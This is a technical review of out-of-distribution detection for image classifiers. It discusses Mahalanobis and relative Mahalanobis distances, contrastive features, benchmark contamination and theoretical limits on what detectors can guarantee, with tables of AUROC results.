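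SVHN's pixels vary less than CIFAR-10's. But Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that SVHN's features varied more in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, even in directions where CIFAR-10's features varied very little.

One experiment tested which directions matter by ordering the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix by variance and leaving some out of the squared Mahalanobis distance. The classifier has 512 features, and the first nine eigenvectors account for about 70% of the variance. The table gives AUROCs with SVHN as the out-of-distribution data.

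| Mean used | Directions used | AUROC, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | All 512 | 93.92 |
| Nearest class mean | 1 to 9 | 88.09 |
| Nearest class mean | 10 to 512 | 94.05 |
| Single mean | All 512 | 93.92 |
| Single mean | 10 to 512 | 93.94 |

Leaving out the nine directions with the most variance did not worsen detection. A single mean worked as well as ten class means, although Lee and colleagues had derived the Mahalanobis distance from a model of the classes. Euclidean distance from the mean reached 89.33.

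The directions that were so useful for detection were very little help in classification. A linear classifier was 94.1% accurate with either the first nine directions or all 512, but only 20.5% accurate with directions 10 to 512, where chance is 10%. This test used directions computed around the single mean, as in the last row of the table. The 88.09 comes instead from directions computed after subtracting class means, and Kamoi and Kobayashi report no equivalent figure for a single mean.

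These results may still be consistent with the idea that good features work because they represent what an image shows, since a direction can represent content without helping to separate the ID classes. For example, a feature that distinguishes digits from objects would hardly vary within CIFAR-10, so it would not help separate cats from trucks, but it would help detect a house number. The directions might also respond to low-level differences between the datasets. An experiment on SVHN cannot separate these two explanations, because SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in both content and low-level properties.

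Small changes in many low-variance directions can greatly increase the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose ID features have a variance of 0.01 in each of 500 directions and OOD features have a variance of 0.02. The average squared Euclidean distance rises by only 5, but the average squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 500 to 1,000.

On pixels, the same weighting probably makes detection worse. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the differences between them have low variance, and smooth OOD images vary even less in these differences than the ID data do. Dividing by the variance gives these differences more weight, which can make smooth OOD images score as more typical than ID images.

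Low-variance directions are not important for every encoder. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) repeated this kind of test on large pretrained networks, with ImageNet as the ID data, in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*. One transformer did best using mainly its low-variance directions. Some other networks came close to their best result with only a few high-variance directions, and others needed most of the spectrum.

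### Objections that still apply

Density depends on the choice of coordinates in feature space just as it does in pixel space. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't change under invertible linear maps, because multiplying every feature vector by an invertible matrix A turns Σ into AΣAᵀ, and A cancels out of the distance. Nonlinear changes do affect it, including the one SSD makes when it divides each feature vector by its length.

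*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) identifies a case in which density is still the best possible score, namely when OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the space. The optimal ranking uses the ratio p_out(z) / p_in(z) of the OOD density to the ID density, and when p_out is constant, this is the same as ranking by low ID density. But data that are uniform in one set of coordinates are not uniform after a nonlinear change of coordinates. Järve and colleagues suspect that a suitable space always exists, but finding it would seem to require knowing how the OOD data are distributed.

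The features are not Gaussian either. SSD's feature vectors all have length 1, so they lie on a sphere, whereas a Gaussian has positive density everywhere. Kamoi and Kobayashi consider it implausible that all classes share one covariance in classifiers, where each class's features tend to spread outwards from the origin in a different direction.

Detection can succeed even when the features are not Gaussian, because AUROC depends only on whether OOD images score higher than ID images, and a threshold set on held-out ID images does not assume a Gaussian. Better features need not be more Gaussian. Barkley and colleagues found that in larger DINOv3 models, the Mahalanobis scores of ID images spread out more, but those of OOD images moved even further out.

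An encoder can also discard the signal a detector needs. If two images have the same features, every detector that uses only those features must give them the same score. In a medical example from Ding and colleagues, the ID images show tissue without tumours and the OOD images show tissue with tumours. The diffusion likelihood reached an AUROC of 61.3% on features from DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs, and 89.4% on features from Uni, a larger encoder trained on tissue images. Later theoretical work on "label blindness" examines when self-supervised training loses the information that defines the classes.

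### The representation and the density model can each fail

Fitting a density to good features does not guarantee good detection. Järve and colleagues fitted several density models to features from pretrained ResNet-18 classifiers from the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives each density model's AUROC against near-OOD data, in percent, alongside that of the KNN distance on the same features. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

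| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 87.3 | 76.2 | 52.2 |
| Gaussian without correlations | 69.2 | 70.5 | 70.9 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 62.9 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Kernel density estimate | 59.6 | 55.3 | 50.7 |
| KNN distance | 90.6 | 80.2 | 81.6 |

On ImageNet-200, the diffusion likelihood is close to chance, although KNN's results show that the features contain a useful signal. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. The kernel density estimate places a small bump of density at every training point. With narrow bumps, it would rank images almost entirely by their distance to the nearest training point, so its poor results are probably due to a badly chosen bump width.

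All three scores did badly on MAE's features, which suggests that the problem is the representation and not the density model. The best score also depends on the encoder. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, the diffusion likelihood was the best label-free score on features from the ViT trained with labels, but the worst on those from ResNet-50d, a convolutional network, where it scored 83.2 compared with 89.7 for KNN. They suggest that the convolutional network's 2,048 features may be harder to model than the transformer's 768.

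Good density estimation should help OOD detection when the features are suitable. Ding and colleagues varied the size and training of diffusion models on DINOv2 features and found that those that fitted the ID data better also detected OOD data better. On pixels, a model that fits the ID data better can be worse at detecting OOD data.

A good fit to the training images does not determine the density elsewhere. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that, for any bounded density, another density can have the same value at every training image and be arbitrarily high at any finite set of foreign images. They keep the original density in balls around the training images, small enough to hold less than half the probability, and move the rest to tiny regions around the foreign images. The density a trained model assigns to foreign images therefore depends on which densities it tends to learn. A single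 Gaussian cannot form such isolated peaks, because its density always falls with Mahalanobis distance from the mean.

The evidence therefore suggests that the likelihood failure depends on both the density model and the representation. The evidence is strongest for far-OOD data such as SVHN, where switching from pixels to features often reverses the ranking. It is less clear how much of SSD's success comes from its features and how much from its simple model, because none of these experiments fits the same single Gaussian to raw pixels. Many of the encoders also learned from labels or from far more images than the ID dataset contains, whereas SSD trained its encoder only on unlabelled ID images.

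## 2020 to 2026: how near and far cases differ

SSD reaches an AUROC of 99.6% against SVHN and 90.6% against CIFAR-100 when CIFAR-10 is the ID data. When CIFAR-100 is the ID data and CIFAR-10 is the OOD data, it reaches only 69.6%. "Near" and "far" are loose labels for such differences, because a single dataset can contain both kinds of image. CIFAR-100 includes leopards, which look much like CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, but also oranges, which resemble nothing in CIFAR-10.

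### Confusion log probability

Winkens and colleagues grade nearness by asking how easily a classifier mistakes OOD images for ID images when it has seen labelled examples of both. They train several classifiers on all the classes of the two datasets and average their predictions. If c_k(x) is the average probability that image x belongs to class k, the confusion log probability (CLP) of a set D of OOD test images is

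CLP(D) = log [ (1/|D|) Σ_{x∈D} Σ_{k∈ID} c_k(x) ]

The inner sum is the total probability that the classifiers give to the ID classes. If it is 0.1 for one OOD image and 0.3 for another, the average is 0.2 and the CLP is ln 0.2 ≈ −1.6. Values close to zero mean near OOD, and large negative values mean far OOD.

The published values come from five ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, noise images and Places365 (scene photographs) together, 486 classes in all. Each OOD class has its own CLP, so the table gives a range for each pair of datasets. The last column converts the range back into probabilities.

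| ID data | OOD data | CLP | Probability given to ID classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.06% to 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | −13.1 to −4.0 | 0.0002% to 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.0006% to 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | −15.7 | 0.00002% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 1.1% to 7.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | −8.6 to −6.4 | 0.02% to 0.17% |

Confusion log probability (CLP) measures how readily classifiers confuse an outlier class with the training classes, and it is higher for nearer classes. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, leopards from CIFAR-100 have a CLP of −1.93 and oak trees −5.34. The classifiers confuse the most remote CIFAR-100 class with CIFAR-10 about as rarely as they do the most confusable digit. Winkens and colleagues added contrastive training to their classifier, which helped most with near classes, raising the AUROC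 by 18 points where the CLP was above −5. Without it, the network did worse than chance on leopards.

Confusion log probability (CLP) is less useful for comparing different dataset pairs. On average, the classifiers assigned CIFAR-100 images to CIFAR-10 classes 8.9% of the time, and CIFAR-10 images to CIFAR-100 classes 1.5% of the time. By this measure, CIFAR-100 is the nearer OOD dataset. Yet every detector that Winkens and colleagues compared on both pairs did better with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, by 9 to 18 points. CLP doesn't account for the fact that a detector fitted to CIFAR-100 has to cover 100 varied classes with 500 training images each.

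The result also depends on how one groups the classes. In *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) computed a separate value for each ID class instead of each OOD class. They got −4.8 to −3.5 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and −7.7 to −4.9 for the reverse. They therefore called the first pair near and the second a mixture of near and far, the opposite of what Winkens and colleagues had concluded. Part of the difference arises because spreading the same total probability over 100 classes instead of 10 lowers each class's value by ln 10, or 2.3.

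CLP requires the OOD images and labels for both datasets. Researchers can therefore use it to grade a benchmark, but a deployed detector cannot use it. A user who had labelled examples of future OOD inputs could train a classifier to recognise them instead.

### Noise from shared directions

Near OOD images share most of their features with the ID data, and the Mahalanobis distance includes these shared features. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) showed this in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* by splitting the squared distance into one term for each eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Each term averages 1 for ID data. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger terms than ID data in the 120 directions with the highest variance, but about the same terms in the rest. Those remaining terms don't help distinguish OOD images from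 ID images, but their random variation adds noise to the total distance.

A simulation that isolates the problem uses 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the first feature, the two ID classes have means of −1 and +1, and the OOD inputs have means of −3 and +3. The other features have the same distribution for ID and OOD inputs. An OOD input typically lies 2 units, or eight standard deviations, from the nearest class mean, so the first feature adds 8² = 64 to its squared Mahalanobis distance.

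That feature alone would separate the groups almost perfectly. But the squared distances of ID inputs average 1,024, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 1,024) ≈ 45, so a shift of 64 leaves a large overlap between the groups. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 83.1%.

This problem may not arise with far OOD data, which can differ from the training data in many directions at once. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that, for SVHN under a CIFAR-10 classifier, leaving out the directions with the most variance did not harm detection. Ren and colleagues found that, for CIFAR-10 under a CIFAR-100 classifier, leaving them out made detection worse, while using only the top 76 directions gave 79.7%, compared with about 75% for all directions. However, they needed OOD data to choose the number 76.

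This pattern does not hold for every network, since one transformer in the tests by Janiak and colleagues relied mainly on its low-variance directions.

### The relative Mahalanobis distance

The 2019 likelihood ratio subtracted the score of a background model from that of a model trained on ID images. Ren and colleagues apply the same idea to features. As in the 2018 distance detector, they compute a mean μ_c for each class and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. They then fit one more Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to all the ID features without regard to class. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

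RMD_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

and the outlier score is its minimum over the classes. To see that this is a likelihood ratio, write out the two Gaussian log-densities and subtract:

log p_c(z) − log p₀(z) = −½ RMD_c(z) + ½ log(det Σ₀ / det Σ)

The last term is the same for every image and every class, so it does not affect the ranking.

The total covariance Σ₀ equals the within-class covariance Σ plus the covariance of the class means. If the class means do not differ along a feature independent of the others, the two Gaussians agree on that feature and its contributions cancel. In the simulation, this removes 1,023 of the 1,024 features. On the remaining feature, an ID input averages 1 under both Gaussians, so the difference is 0. An OOD input averages 65 under the nearest class and about 8.5 under the broad Gaussian, a difference of about 56, and the AUROC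 rises to 100%.

The gains on real data are smaller. The table gives AUROCs in percent, with the ID data named first. The last column gives the results of scoring each image by the classifier's highest class probability.

| Features | Datasets | Plain distance | Relative distance | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
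| Classifier trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Classifier trained from scratch | Known / new bacteria | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
| Frozen ViT | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 79.9 | – |
| Frozen CLIP | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 71.4 | 81.8 | – |
| Fine-tuned ViT | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

ViT is a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with about 21,000 classes, and CLIP is trained to match images with their captions. The relative distance helps most on frozen pretrained features, which describe many things unrelated to the ID classes. It no longer helps after fine-tuning on those classes, and Ren and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative features. Janiak and colleagues later saw the same pattern on ImageNet, with the largest gains for models that had not been fine-tuned on it.

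In the classifiers trained from scratch, the relative distance improves on a weak score but outperforms the classifier's own confidence by only 0.4 to 2.5 points. It is also more stable during training. On the bacteria, the plain distance fell from 66.2% early in training to 53.1% by the end, although the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy.

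This cancellation can make the relative distance miss an input that is extremely unusual in a way that doesn't distinguish the ID classes. Suppose an input lies 100 standard deviations from the mean in a feature on which all the classes agree. That feature adds 10,000 to both distances, so their difference doesn't change.

### A single cluster leaves nothing after subtraction

SSD treats all its ID features as one cluster. With one cluster, μ_c equals μ₀ and Σ equals Σ₀, so the relative distance is zero for every image and the AUROC is 50%. The correction needs ID data that is divided into groups, normally by class label.

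A label-free detector could use k-means clusters instead. SSD's published tests predate the relative distance, so they do not cover this. In those tests, clustering the features of the last block made the plain distance worse. The general version of SSD also gives each cluster its own covariance matrix, so a proper likelihood ratio would need an extra log-determinant for each cluster. Alternatively, the detector could fit the background Gaussian to a broad collection of other images, but choosing the collection means guessing what the OOD data will look like.

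The quality of the features also matters here. Ren and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to their supervised classifier's features and got 52.9% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, close to chance. SSD used the same kind of score on contrastive features and reached 69.6% on the same pair.

### Fine-tuned transformers

The largest early improvement on near OOD came from better features. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan took transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned them on the labelled ID images, and measured the plain Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the AUROC rose from an earlier best of about 85% to 96.2%. With the datasets swapped, it reached 98.5%.

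For comparison, Fort and colleagues sorted images from the two datasets themselves and estimated their own AUROC at 96%. This was the easier version of the task because they only had to remember CIFAR-10's ten classes, and they do not claim that 96% is the best a person can do.

The architecture mattered as well as the pretraining. BiT, a convolutional network also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, reached 81.7%, and a much larger version reached 90.1%. An MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention, reached 95.3%.

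This method used labels in pretraining, in fine-tuning and in computing the class means. To test the effect of labels in pretraining, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned DINO, which had been pretrained without them. It scored 88.8%, compared with 93.1% for a label-pretrained transformer whose fine-tuning they stopped early to match DINO's accuracy. Supervised pretraining added about four points in this comparison, but DINO still beat the earlier record. Frozen DINOv3 features have since reached 94.3% without labels.

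Pretraining also exposes the network to objects that the ID data exclude. ImageNet-21k, for example, contains vehicles and animals like those in CIFAR-10. This exposure may not explain much of the gain. In a later test with ImageNet as the ID data, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked whether pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more with OOD classes it covered than with others, and found no substantial difference.

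Actual OOD examples raised the scores further. When Fort and colleagues trained a small classifier on the transformer's features with one image from each OOD class, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 reached 98.7%. With ten images per class it reached 99.5%.

### Contrastive features scored with and without labels

SSD's results suggest that contrastive features can do well on near OOD without labels. Keshtmand and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared an ordinary classifier, a contrastive network trained with labels, and MoCo, a contrastive method that, like SimCLR, treats each image as its own class (instance discrimination). They scored the features by Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which needs labels, and by a kernel density estimate, which does not. The figures are AUROCs in percent.

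| ID / OOD data | Score | Classifier | MoCo | Contrastive with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Mahalanobis | 89.1 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Kernel density | 95.0 | 57.4 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 87.5 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Kernel density | 88.3 | 57.6 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 73.1 | 61.4 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Kernel density | 72.6 | 56.9 | 73.6 |

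They conclude that instance discrimination suits far OOD but is ineffective on near OOD. The Mahalanobis rows support this for the pairs shown, although that score uses labels, which MoCo's training did not. With the label-free score, MoCo is close to chance on SVHN too. Even the labelled score fails on one far pair, with MoCo scoring 39.8% when CIFAR-100 is the ID data and the handwritten digits of MNIST are the OOD data.

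SSD reached 90.6% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with no labels at any stage, so these results are not a limit on label-free contrastive learning. The two experiments differ in several ways. Keshtmand and colleagues used a temperature of 0.07, and low temperatures damaged detection in SSD's tests. They also used a 128-number output instead of 2,048 features, and their label-free score was a kernel density estimate instead of the distance from a single mean. The choice of score cannot fully explain the difference in results, because the kernel density estimate did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on the two networks trained with labels.

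They attribute the near-OOD result to how the classes are arranged. They fitted a Gaussian to each class and another to the whole ID dataset, then summed the divergences between the class Gaussians and the overall one. The total for CIFAR-10 was 44 with MoCo and 194 with contrastive training that used labels, and for CIFAR-100 it was 97 and 1,604. MoCo's classes are therefore much more like the dataset as a whole, so a new class with the same general properties can fall among them undetected. The relative Mahalanobis distance would probably gain little on such features even if labels were available, since it relies on the difference between the class Gaussians and the overall one.

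### Benchmarks with ID objects in the OOD images

OpenOOD v1.5 reports near and far OOD results separately. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets are MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR. They preferred whole datasets to the common practice of splitting one dataset by class (adjacent OOD), because a split leaves too few classes to represent realistic problems.

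For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21k categories. Its designers chose categories by their distance from ImageNet's classes in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) after finding that many supposed OOD images showed objects from ImageNet classes. They inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and set aside the unclear cases.

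| OOD test set for ImageNet | Images that contain an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% |

Some errors came from overlapping categories, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others came from objects that happened to be in the picture. For example, photographs of table knives often include a plate, which is an ImageNet class, and the "striped" category of Textures contains zebras.

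Such images limit the performance a detector can reach on the benchmark. A perfect detector would give the 41.6% of SSB-hard images that are contaminated the same scores as other ID images. It would rank every true OOD image correctly against the ID test images, but would be right in only half of the comparisons with contaminated images, so its AUROC would be 0.584 + 0.5 × 0.416 ≈ 0.79. Its FPR95 would be 0.95 × 41.6%, or about 40%. OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out 20 of SSB-hard's 1,000 categories, which can remove only a small part of the contamination. Some of the apparent difficulty of near-OOD detection on ImageNet therefore probably comes from labelling error.

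The errors also favour weaker models. A good network that recognises oranges behind a fruit bat and accepts the image is marked wrong, while a weaker network that misses the oranges may reject the image and be marked correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for the highest class probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance.

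NINCO contains 5,879 individually checked images in 64 classes and is still difficult. A pretrained ViT scored by Mahalanobis distance had the best average result of the model and scoring combinations tested, but it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of doughnuts as in-distribution. ImageNet classifiers tend to call the seals sea lions and confuse the doughnuts with bagels.

A ViT trained on ImageNet-21k, whose classes include fur seals, identified 92% of the fur seals correctly and misclassified only 6% as sea lions. An OOD class can therefore be almost impossible to detect without labelled examples even when it is easy to separate with them. CLP would understate the difficulty of such a class because it relies on labelled examples.

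Very simple images can cause failures too. Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 sets of synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones, that any good detector should reject. On a ConvNeXt classifier, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while the highest class probability rejected them all. Plain and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 models. A detector that works well on photographs could therefore accept the image from a covered camera lens, much as Glow assigns a high likelihood to a uniform grey image.

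### Rankings that change between benchmarks

A detector that leads on one benchmark can do badly on another. Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods and found that none was consistently best. The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for five scores computed from ordinary trained classifiers.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
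| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| KNN distance | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH discards most of the activations in a late layer before computing a confidence score. It is the worst of the five methods on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. The ranking can also change between near and far data for the same classifier. On ImageNet, KNN scores 5.0 points higher than the class probability on far OOD but 4.9 points lower on near OOD.

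The relative Mahalanobis distance beats the plain one in every column, including those for far OOD, so its insensitivity to shared features does not seem to matter much on these photographs. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also found the plain distance weak on near OOD. Adjusting the covariance matrix raised the plain distance's average AUROC over four near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8%, and also improved the relative distance.

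Whether near or far OOD data is harder to detect depends on the score as well as on the images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the highest class probability reached 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far ones, while the plain Mahalanobis distance reached 58.7% on the near sets and 69.4% on the far ones.

Researchers already knew before OpenOOD v1.5 that detector rankings were inconsistent. Barkley and colleagues cite *No True State-of-the-Art?*, by Tajwar and colleagues, for the finding that no detector consistently beats the others across datasets. Averaging over several benchmarks can hide such reversals, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing results for every OOD class.

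### Artefacts that resemble the object of interest

Research on near OOD usually assumes that detection becomes harder as inputs become more similar to the training data. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found an exception. They trained classifiers of skin lesions on photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then used photographs that contained them as OOD data. Most of the 40 detection methods tested detected red marks, which were similar in colour to the reddish lesions, more easily than black, green or purple ones.

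The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. In later versions, people were more likely to notice unexpected objects that resembled what they were watching.

Digitally changing the colour of the charts produced a similar effect, so differences between the photographs did not fully explain it. In a test on chest X-rays, changing the training images reversed the effect. When the classifier learned from normal images, in which the heart is bright, the Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. After Anthony and colleagues darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, the distance detected dark squares better.

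On the skin photographs, detectors based on features lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the artefact's colour differed from the lesion's, while those based on the classifier's confidence lost 1.5. Anthony and colleagues found that colour differences lay mostly along directions in which the features already varied a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight.

However, the comparison with human attention may be misleading, because some detectors that do not use the classifier, including a normalizing flow, showed the same effect. The colours in the training images may therefore explain part of the effect, whatever region the classifier relies on. The X-ray test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because darkening the hearts changed both the training images and the classifier.

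Most of the study's near-OOD tests add an artefact to a familiar type of image instead of showing a new class, and the two industrial tests with new defects have only 16 and 18 OOD images. But the artefacts matter in practice, since the lesion classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 points on photographs with purple ink.

Random colour changes during training did not reliably help. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to the artefact's colour narrowed the gap for several feature-based methods. Anthony and colleagues identified those directions from photographs with colour charts and tested the correction on ink marks. The correction therefore carried over to another artefact, but finding the directions still required OOD examples.

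## 2021 to 2025: proofs of what detectors cannot guarantee

No detector leads on every benchmark, partly for mathematical reasons. A score reduces an image to one number, so it must ignore many of the ways images can differ. When a detector is trained without labels, nothing in its training identifies which differences define a class. Between 2021 and 2025, several groups proved that these two facts limit what detectors can guarantee.

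### Every score misses something

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, who blamed the likelihood failure on estimation error, also proved a limit on every detector that judges one input at a time, even one that knows the ID distribution P exactly. Unless its score gives practically every ID input a different value, the detector does no better than chance on some other distribution Q. At every threshold, it flags the same share of inputs from Q as from P.

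The proof replaces each ID input with another from the same level set, which is the set of inputs with the same score. The replacement is chosen with probabilities that differ from P's within that set. This changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The density of a standard Gaussian in two dimensions is constant on each circle around the origin. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath construct two OOD distributions from this Gaussian. For the first, they flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs, so (0.6, −0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8). For the second, they move every point along its circle to the diagonal, so the same point becomes about (0.71, 0.71). All three points have the same density because they lie at distance 1 from the origin. A density score therefore cannot separate either distribution from the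 original, even though the second lies entirely on a line that a Gaussian sample has zero probability of landing on.

The squared Mahalanobis distance has the same level sets here, so it fails too. In SSD's 2,048-dimensional feature space, the level sets are ellipsoids instead of circles, and SSD would miss any OOD images whose distances from the mean were distributed like those of ID images. The 2019 typicality test also fails on both distributions because its score depends only on the density.

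Other scores would detect these distributions. The difference between the two coordinates is zero for every point on the diagonal, which identifies the second distribution perfectly. Checking whether the coordinates have the same sign gives an AUROC of 0.75 on the first, the best possible result because half of the ID points also pass the check. But each new score has its own level sets, and therefore its own undetectable distributions. A batch of inputs can provide more information than a single input. For example, the coordinates in the first distribution have a correlation of about 0.64, compared with zero for ID points.

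The proposition doesn't show that these undetectable distributions resemble anything a camera would record. In practice, it means that comparisons between detectors make sense only for a stated range of OOD data. A likelihood ratio, for example, is the best possible score if its background model matches the OOD distribution, but it performs less well on other distributions.

### When more training data can help

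The proposition concerns a fixed score, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when an algorithm can learn a good detection rule from ID examples alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, they call detection learnable for a family of pairs of ID and OOD distributions if one algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error on every pair as its training set grows.

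A necessary condition is that a single rule can achieve the lowest possible error on ID data and on OOD data at the same time. Overlap between the distributions can make this impossible. Suppose ID inputs are uniform between 0 and 2 and OOD inputs are uniform between 1 and 3. A detector that accepts every input up to 2 makes no mistakes on ID inputs but accepts half of the OOD inputs. Lowering the cutoff to 1 removes those mistakes but rejects half of the ID inputs.

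If 10% of incoming inputs are OOD, the first rule is wrong 5% of the time and the second 45% of the time. If 90% are OOD, these figures swap. The ID training examples are the same in both situations, so they cannot show which rule to choose.

Detection can be unlearnable even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping pairs of distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so meeting it offers little reassurance about any real training set.

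The prospects are better for far-OOD data. If a fixed gap separates it from the ID data, detection is learnable with a suitable class of models. Near-OOD data may overlap with the ID data, and Fang and colleagues leave open the question of when detecting it is feasible.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition by letting the required number of examples depend on the distribution. They found that detection can still be unlearnable when the distributions do not overlap, because an input very close to a training example could belong to either one. But it is learnable if there is a known gap τ, or if the distributions do not overlap and either the ID or the OOD density is smooth enough.

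When the gap between ID and OOD inputs is known, the general procedure amounts to accepting an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. No OOD input can be that close, so the detector never accepts one. It wrongly rejects ID inputs in regions the training set does not cover, but these mistakes become rarer as the set grows. In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, covering the ID region could take an enormous number of examples.

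Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do better than the pessimistic theorems imply because real data have helpful properties. They mention that a suitably trained network might separate ID and OOD data in its features. This leaves open whether training without labels would create such a gap for an unfamiliar class.

### The label blindness theorem

In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) identify a condition under which label-free training is certain to fail. Their argument uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures in bits how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. It is zero when a and b are independent.

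They assume that training finds features z that minimize

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

Here x is the image and y is the correct answer to the training task, such as the angle of a rotation. The first term penalizes all information the features keep about the image. The second term rewards information that helps with the task, and β sets the weight of this second term.

Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and x₁ alone determines the answer to the training task. The theorem states that, among all features sufficient for the task, those with the lowest loss satisfy

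I(x₂; z) = 0

If the classes depend only on x₂, the features therefore contain no information about them. Choosing some classes as ID data doesn't change this, because selecting images by x₂ gives no information about x₁.

For example, suppose each image shows a circle, square, triangle or star in one of four colours, with every combination equally common. The training task is to name the colour, but the classes are the shapes. The ID data contain the first three shapes, and stars are OOD.

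Features that record only the colour hold 2 bits and are enough to solve the task, so their loss is 2 − 2β. Also recording which of the three ID shapes appears adds log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits without helping with the task, which raises the loss to 3.58 − 2β. The colour-only features therefore have the lower loss for any β. With these features, a red star looks the same as a red circle, and stars come in the same mix of colours as the ID shapes, so every score computed from them has an AUROC of 0.5 on stars.

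This kind of blindness is more serious than the weakness in the 2021 proposition, because changing the score cannot repair it. It can also go unnoticed. If the stars were all purple, a colour the network had never seen, a detector might catch them by their colour without representing shape. Yang, Yu and Desell argue that benchmarks that take their OOD images from another dataset can hide blindness in this way.

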